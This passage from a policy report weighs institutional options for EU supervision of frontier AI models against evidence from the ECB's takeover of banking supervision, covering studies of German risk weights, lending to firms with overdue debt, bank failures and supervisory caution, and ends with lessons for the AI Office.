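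| Commission unit, as now | Weakest: the same department promotes AI, and commissioners who handle trade share the decision | More than 40 safety staff, close to the people who draft the law | Already running | Parliament questions the commissioner and can dismiss the whole Commission; EU courts |
| Ring-fenced Commission unit | Better: commissioners can still say no, but only in public | The same staff | Months by internal decision, a year or more by law | As now, plus a public record of refusals |
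| Agency with an executive board | Strong in individual cases, weaker where the Commission must approve a policy choice | Can concentrate on enforcement, but is further from lawmaking | Three to four years or more | Hearings, appeal board, EU courts; no removal for an unpopular decision |
| ECB-style body | Strongest, with protection in the treaties | Could set its own pay, as the ECB does | Probably a decade, with treaty change | Hearings, review panel, EU courts; legislators would find mistakes hard to correct |

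The agency would be less independent in practice than it appears in its column. Under the Meroni doctrine, a decision to keep a powerful American model off the market would probably go back to the commissioners, and Washington would fight that decision harder than any other. An ECB-style body could make the decision alone, but then a handful of officials would decide for 450 million people how much danger is worth accepting, and voters could do very little about it.

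The choice also depends on whether politics interferes with AI cases, which nobody can yet know. The Commission could help by recording when the AI Office's staff propose each decision and when the commissioners take it, and by publishing both dates once a case closes. If proposed decisions against American developers wait much longer than others, the 2028 evaluation would have better evidence than press reports about Google.

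## What central banking supervision has changed

The ECB took over only the largest banks in November 2014, so economists can estimate what it changed by comparing them with the banks left under national supervision. They measure how much the banks that moved changed after the transfer, and subtract how much the banks that stayed changed over the same period. A recession or a new EU rule that affects both groups equally then drops out. For example, the average risk weights of the large German banks that moved rose by 5.7 points, and those of the banks that stayed with the German authorities fell by 1.2 points, so the estimate is

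5.7 − (−1.2) = 6.9 points.

The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. That is doubtful, because the ECB took over supervision of the biggest banks, some of which also faced new capital surcharges in the same years. The more convincing studies partly avoid this problem by comparing banks that lend to the same company.

### Two banks, one borrower

The German figures come from *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022), which uses the Bundesbank's loan register for 2008 to 2017. It covers the 43 German banks that calculate risk weights with their own models, of which 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 did not. The models estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year. Supervisors have to approve the models, so a lenient supervisor can let a bank hold less capital without any change in the rules.

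Two banks that lend to the same company should judge its chance of default about equally. After the transfer, banks under the ECB raised their risk weights for the same borrower by about 7 points compared with banks under German supervision. Suppose a bank has lent a company €100 million and must hold capital worth 15% of its risk-weighted assets. The increase then costs it

€100 million × 0.07 × 0.15 = €1.05 million

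in additional capital. Loss rates on the loans did not change relative to those at the other banks, so the banks under the ECB had probably not just started making riskier loans.

Before the transfer, the larger banks' risk weights for the same borrower were 8.2 points lower than smaller banks', although the larger banks lost more on these loans. The gap disappeared under the ECB. Haselmann and colleagues found no similar leniency towards banks with heavy losses, so the German authorities seem to have favoured large banks rather than troubled ones. Among banks of similar size under the ECB, those with fewer German officials in their joint supervisory team reported higher risk weights, which is good evidence that it matters who supervises.

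The ECB seems to have known less about the banks, though. The models of ECB-supervised banks became worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones among the safer loans, while the models of banks under German supervision improved. The spread of the ECB-supervised banks' default estimates also narrowed by 6% relative to the other banks. A supervisor that pushes every bank towards the same cautious estimate can lead banks to give similar estimates to borrowers with different risks.

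The main weakness of the study is its comparison group, which consists of only 14 banks in one country whose own lending also changed. Banks under the ECB cut their lending to the same company by about 10% more than the comparison banks did, and cut it most for risky borrowers. Smaller banks took on more of the risky lending and nearly all of the risky corporate bonds. If large banks cut lending by 5% and small ones raised theirs by 5%, the measured gap would be about 10%, even though the borrower may have lost little credit overall. However, companies that had relied on the large banks ended up with lower sales, investment and employment than other companies, which indicates that some credit did disappear.

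### Credit to companies that had stopped paying

*Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) combines the credit registers of 15 countries, which provide more than 280 million observations of bank lending to companies between June 2012 and December 2017. It measures a company's risk by the share of its debt that was more than 90 days overdue, and tests whether banks became less willing to lend to riskier companies once the ECB supervised them.

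ECB supervision reduced credit to companies with more overdue debt. For a company whose share of overdue debt was one standard deviation higher, a typical step up in risk, the reduction was about 8% in the countries that the debt crisis had hit hardest (in the main sample Italy, Portugal and Spain) and about 5% elsewhere. Companies with no overdue debt got about 11% more credit in the crisis countries, and lending to the more productive industries did not fall. These results suggest that banks stopped propping up customers who would never repay, roughly as critics of national supervisors had hoped.

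The timing also fits. Banks in the crisis countries changed their lending to risky companies in the second half of 2014, when the ECB took over, although they had known about the transfer for at least a year. In the Czech Republic and Romania, which were outside the system, Altavilla and colleagues found no such change at banks large enough to have qualified.

The evidence is thin outside the crisis countries. The effect there disappeared when the researchers compared loans to the same company at the same time, and also when they compared only the three smallest banks under the ECB in each country with the three largest under national supervision. Three of the four authors worked at the ECB and the data are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check the result, though the *Journal of Finance* has accepted a later version of the paper.

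The researchers are less sure why the ECB was stricter. In the 2020 version of the paper, the effect was stronger in countries with weaker public institutions and at very large banks, with assets of several hundred billion euros. It was no stronger at the biggest bank in each country. This fits the model of national incentives, because a very large bank does much of its damage abroad when it fails, while the biggest bank in a small country like Slovakia does not. *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024), the later version, adds the qualifications, training and number of national supervisors, and the number of jobs in the borrowers' industries, as possible explanations. Governments could have fixed some of the problem at home if it came from poorly trained supervisors, but more training would not have helped if supervisors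 were protecting jobs.

The two studies differ on whether nationally supervised banks took over the risky lending that banks under the ECB gave up. In Germany they did, but in the 15-country data they did not, and if anything they cut credit to the same companies. The type of borrower may explain the difference, since few banks want a customer who has already stopped paying, whereas a German company with an above-average chance of default can still be attractive to a smaller bank.

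### Banks that changed before the ECB arrived

Banks could work out from early 2013 whether they would move to ECB supervision. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2016), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe*, used annual accounts for 2011 to 2014 to compare 103 banks that expected to move with 233 that did not. In 2013 and 2014, loan growth at the first group was 4.6 to 5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. They found no such gap in 2012.

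The banks' ratio of equity to assets also rose by 0.72 points, from a sample average of 9.75%, although they had not raised significantly more equity than the others. A bank with €9.75 billion of equity and €100 billion of assets can reach the higher ratio without new equity only by shrinking its assets to

€9.75 billion ÷ 0.1047 ≈ €93 billion.

The bank has to give up about €7 billion of loans and other assets. Raising equity would have been better for the economy, but shareholders dislike it because it dilutes their stake.

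Fiordelisi and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new supervisor from that of the 2014 entry examination, since the ECB carried out both. However, they found that the best-capitalised banks, which had little to fear from the examination, cut lending about as much as the average bank moving to ECB supervision. This suggests that banks expected stricter supervision to last. The data end in the year the ECB took over, so they don't show whether lending recovered.

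This finding is in some tension with the 15-country study, which found no clear change before late 2014. Banks may have first reduced lending to all types of borrowers and only later become more selective.

### Seven years of ECB supervision

The newest study, *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026), follows banks for much longer, using annual accounts for 3,804 banks in 18 euro-area countries from 2010 to 2021. Banks under the ECB had a Tier 1 capital ratio (a measure of high-quality capital) about 1.5 percentage points higher than would be expected from their own past and from the other banks. Their loan growth also fluctuated about 17% less. Their lending grew 2.7 percentage points a year less, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

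Nationally supervised banks lent more in countries where the ECB supervised a larger share of the banking system, which is closer to the German result than to the 15-country one. The stabilising effect was also greater where national supervisors had less training before 2014, in line with the 2024 explanation. The data are weak because annual accounts cannot show whether a bank lent less because it refused customers or because fewer asked, and Baum and colleagues describe their results as associations, not effects. They repeated the analysis with large banks that had stayed under national supervision, as if these had moved to the ECB, and found no such association.

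The figures for the whole banking system look much better than any of these estimates. Bad loans peaked at more than €1 trillion at the end of 2014. They fell from about 7% of lending in 2015 to about 2% in 2021 and have stayed near that level since. The highest-quality capital at the banks the ECB supervises rose from about 13% of risk-weighted assets in 2015 to about 16% in 2025.

Factors other than ECB supervision also contributed to these changes. The economy recovered, interest rates near or below zero helped borrowers to repay, and stricter EU capital rules took effect for all banks over the same years. Italy from 2016 and Greece from 2019 guaranteed securities backed by bad loans, which made it easier for banks to sell them. Baum and colleagues estimate that the bad-loan ratio fell by only 0.6 points more at banks under the ECB, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. Their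 estimate gives small and large banks equal weight, so it cannot be converted directly into a share of the five-point fall. Still, it does not support the claim that moving supervision to the ECB caused most of that fall. The evidence of an effect is stronger for capital, where the estimated effect is about half the rise in the system as a whole.

The EU moved banking supervision to the ECB because weak banks and weak governments were making each other weaker. Cuadros-Solas, Salvador and Suárez (2023) studied this link and found that governments had better credit ratings after their largest banks came under ECB supervision, which they attribute to more resilient banks with more stable funding. The ECB also began buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015, so the effects of supervision and bond buying are hard to separate.

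### Banco Popular and the Veneto banks

The ECB had supervised Banco Popular for two and a half years when the Spanish bank failed in June 2017. The problems with its old property loans were already known. It had raised €2.5 billion from shareholders in 2016 and then reported a loss of about €3.5 billion for that year. At the end of March 2017 its capital was still slightly above the required level, so the capital requirement that the ECB relies on gave no warning of the failure. Customers then withdrew billions of euros within days, and on 6 June the ECB declared that the bank was failing because it could not keep meeting its payments. Shareholders and junior bondholders lost about €4 billion. Depositors and taxpayers lost nothing, a much better result than in most bank failures of 2008.

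Less than three weeks later the ECB declared two banks in the Veneto region of northern Italy failing, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca. Both had fallen short in the 2014 examination. In 2015 ECB inspectors found that the Vicenza bank had lent customers money to buy its own shares. Capital raised this way is worth very little because the bank has in effect paid for it itself. A fund set up by Italian financial firms put about €3.5 billion into the two banks in 2016 and lost it. In June 2017 the Italian state paid about €4.8 billion and offered guarantees of up to €12 billion so that a stronger bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, would take over the healthy parts.

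ECB inspectors deserve credit for finding within a year the fake capital that the Italian authorities had missed for years. But the banks stayed open for about two more years. When a bank is closed early, somebody has to bear the losses, and the ECB had no money to cover them and no power to make Italy pay.

### Greensill

Greensill Bank in Bremen was far too small to be on the ECB's list of directly supervised banks, so BaFin, the German supervisor, was responsible for it. The bank collected savings through online platforms and passed them to its parent group, which financed companies' unpaid bills. Its balance sheet grew from under €1 billion in 2018 to about €4.5 billion at the end of 2020, and much of the money went to the companies of one steel magnate, Sanjeev Gupta. BaFin froze the bank in March 2021, after auditors could not find evidence for some of the receivables in its accounts.

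German private banks' deposit-protection scheme paid Greensill Bank's savers around €3 billion. Dozens of German towns had unprotected deposits there and stood to lose several hundred million euros. The ECB had the power to take over the bank's supervision, but someone would first have had to notice how fast it was growing and how much it depended on one customer. BaFin was best placed to notice. The German study found that risky lending moved towards smaller banks after 2014. Greensill was an extreme case, so it doesn't prove that pattern, but it shows what can happen when the strict supervisor covers only the large firms.

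### Slow to escalate

Even a central supervisor can be slow to act on the problems it finds. In a 2023 report on the ECB's supervision of credit risk, the EU's auditors found that it did not raise capital requirements in proportion as banks became riskier. For the riskier banks, it tended to set requirements near the bottom of the range its own method suggested. When banks had serious weaknesses in their controls year after year, the ECB often did not take tougher measures.

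Outside experts whom the ECB had asked to assess its yearly review reached a similar view in April 2023. They thought the ECB had quickly built a solid system but relied too heavily on capital requirements and too little on its other powers. More capital helps a bank survive a bad business model but does not improve the model. The experts wanted supervisors to use more judgement, follow fewer mechanical steps and press banks harder to fix poor governance. The ECB has since made more use of deadlines backed by daily penalties.

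It is unclear why the ECB held back. Supervisors who push a weak bank hard may frighten its depositors and cause the failure they want to prevent. They also have to defend each measure in court, and a bank that promises to improve next year gives everyone a reason to wait. These pressures have nothing to do with nationality, so moving supervision to Frankfurt did not remove them.

The euro area still has no common deposit insurance. National schemes guarantee deposits of up to €100,000, so if the ECB makes a mistake in supervising a bank, a national scheme may have to pay. Governments know this, and some national authorities still insist that foreign-owned banks keep capital and cash inside the country, which makes it harder for a bank to use spare money in one country to cover a loss in another. Opponents of a common scheme, mainly in Germany, argue that banks should first reduce their bad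 loans and their holdings of their own governments' debt. Bad loans have fallen a long way since the debate began, but banks still hold their own governments' debt.

### Cost, distance and lost credit

The cost of ECB supervision is the weakest of the critics' complaints. At about €690 million a year, the €41 billion that Spain borrowed to rescue its banks would pay for

€41 billion ÷ €0.69 billion ≈ 59 years

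of supervision. One avoided rescue on that scale every half-century would be enough to justify the ECB's spending, though nobody can show that it has avoided one. The sum leaves out what banks spend on answering supervisors' questions, for which there is no reliable figure. Banks complain about the volume of requests and the uniform templates.

The complaint about distance is better supported. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, weighs a large central supervisor's economies of scale and broader view against its greater distance from banks and less specialised knowledge. The decline in the German banks' risk models suggests that this loss of knowledge is real. The ECB uses joint teams to bring in local knowledge, but the same German study found that teams with more local members were more lenient.

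Critics also argue that stricter supervision deprives the economy of useful credit. Beck, Ampudia and Popov, in *Out with the New, In with the Old?*, found that companies borrowing from banks supervised by the ECB invested less in intangible assets, such as software and patents, invested more in physical assets, and held more cash. Their long-term debt and labour productivity fell. Banks can seize physical assets more easily than intangible ones, so cautious banks prefer borrowers with physical assets. *Bank supervision and non-performing loan cleansing* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for the ECB's 2018 guidance on covering new bad loans. Banks got rid of old bad loans faster, but the banks most affected lent less readily to risky companies, and their borrowers invested less and grew more slowly.

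Defenders can point out that credit to healthy companies rose in the 15-country data, and that smaller banks replaced some of the lending that large banks cut. Both points have merit, but they do not fully answer the critics, who worry about young firms without collateral. A company with no overdue debt in a productive industry may still be an established firm with plenty of collateral. In VoxEU, Beck and co-authors relate this to an older dispute. Some economists found that countries with steadier growth also grow faster, while others found that fast-growing countries have more financial crises, because risk-taking produces both growth and crises. Studies of a few years around 2014 cannot settle that dispute, since the benefit of avoiding a crisis appears only when the crisis would have happened.

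### What could carry over to AI

The most promising result for frontier AI is the uniform treatment of banks in Germany after the ECB became a supervisor there. Large developers run many of the tests on their own models and choose how hard to probe, much as large banks calculate their own risk weights. A central supervisor that sees every developer's methods can notice when one developer regularly finds less danger than its competitors do in similar models. Researchers could check this for banks by comparing two that had lent to the same company. The nearest equivalent for AI is to have the same people run the same test on several developers' models.

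However, part of the German improvement came from replacing a lenient supervisor, and frontier models in the EU never had a lenient supervisor to replace. Any gain from central supervision of AI would therefore have to come from correcting what developers say about themselves.

Banks prepared for a stricter supervisor almost two years ahead by shrinking, the easiest way available to them. AI developers could also take easy routes, such as training a model just below the threshold of 10^25 operations, rushing a release before a new duty takes effect, or keeping a strong model for internal use, where the AI Office's authority is in dispute. Some anticipation would be welcome, for example if a developer fixed a leaking test environment because it expected an inspection. The banks' response suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what the supervisor measures, since shrinking improves a bank's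 capital ratio.

Risky business may also move to less closely supervised AI models, as it moved to smaller banks in Germany. A customer refused by a large developer can turn to a weaker model under lighter duties, or to an open-weight model that runs on the customer's own computers. This matters less if the weaker model cannot do the dangerous task, but the best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier.

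Other findings depend on features of banking. The loss of local knowledge should be smaller for AI, because there was little to lose. The effects on bad loans and steadier lending have no clear counterpart in AI, and neither does the problem of deposit insurance. The danger of a bank run may have made the ECB cautious, but a developer whose model is taken off the market loses revenue without facing a run. The AI Office may therefore be freer to act early, although the courts and the wish to give a firm another chance could slow it down, as they may have slowed the ECB.

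It will also be much harder to find out whether AI supervision works. Economists could study the ECB because thousands of banks stayed outside its direct supervision and registers had recorded banks' loans for years. AI supervision has no such comparison group, because the AI Office is responsible for general-purpose models of every size, and too few developers are close to the 10^25 threshold for a statistical comparison across it. Evaluators would mostly have to compare the same developers before and after August 2026, while the models were changing faster than banks do.
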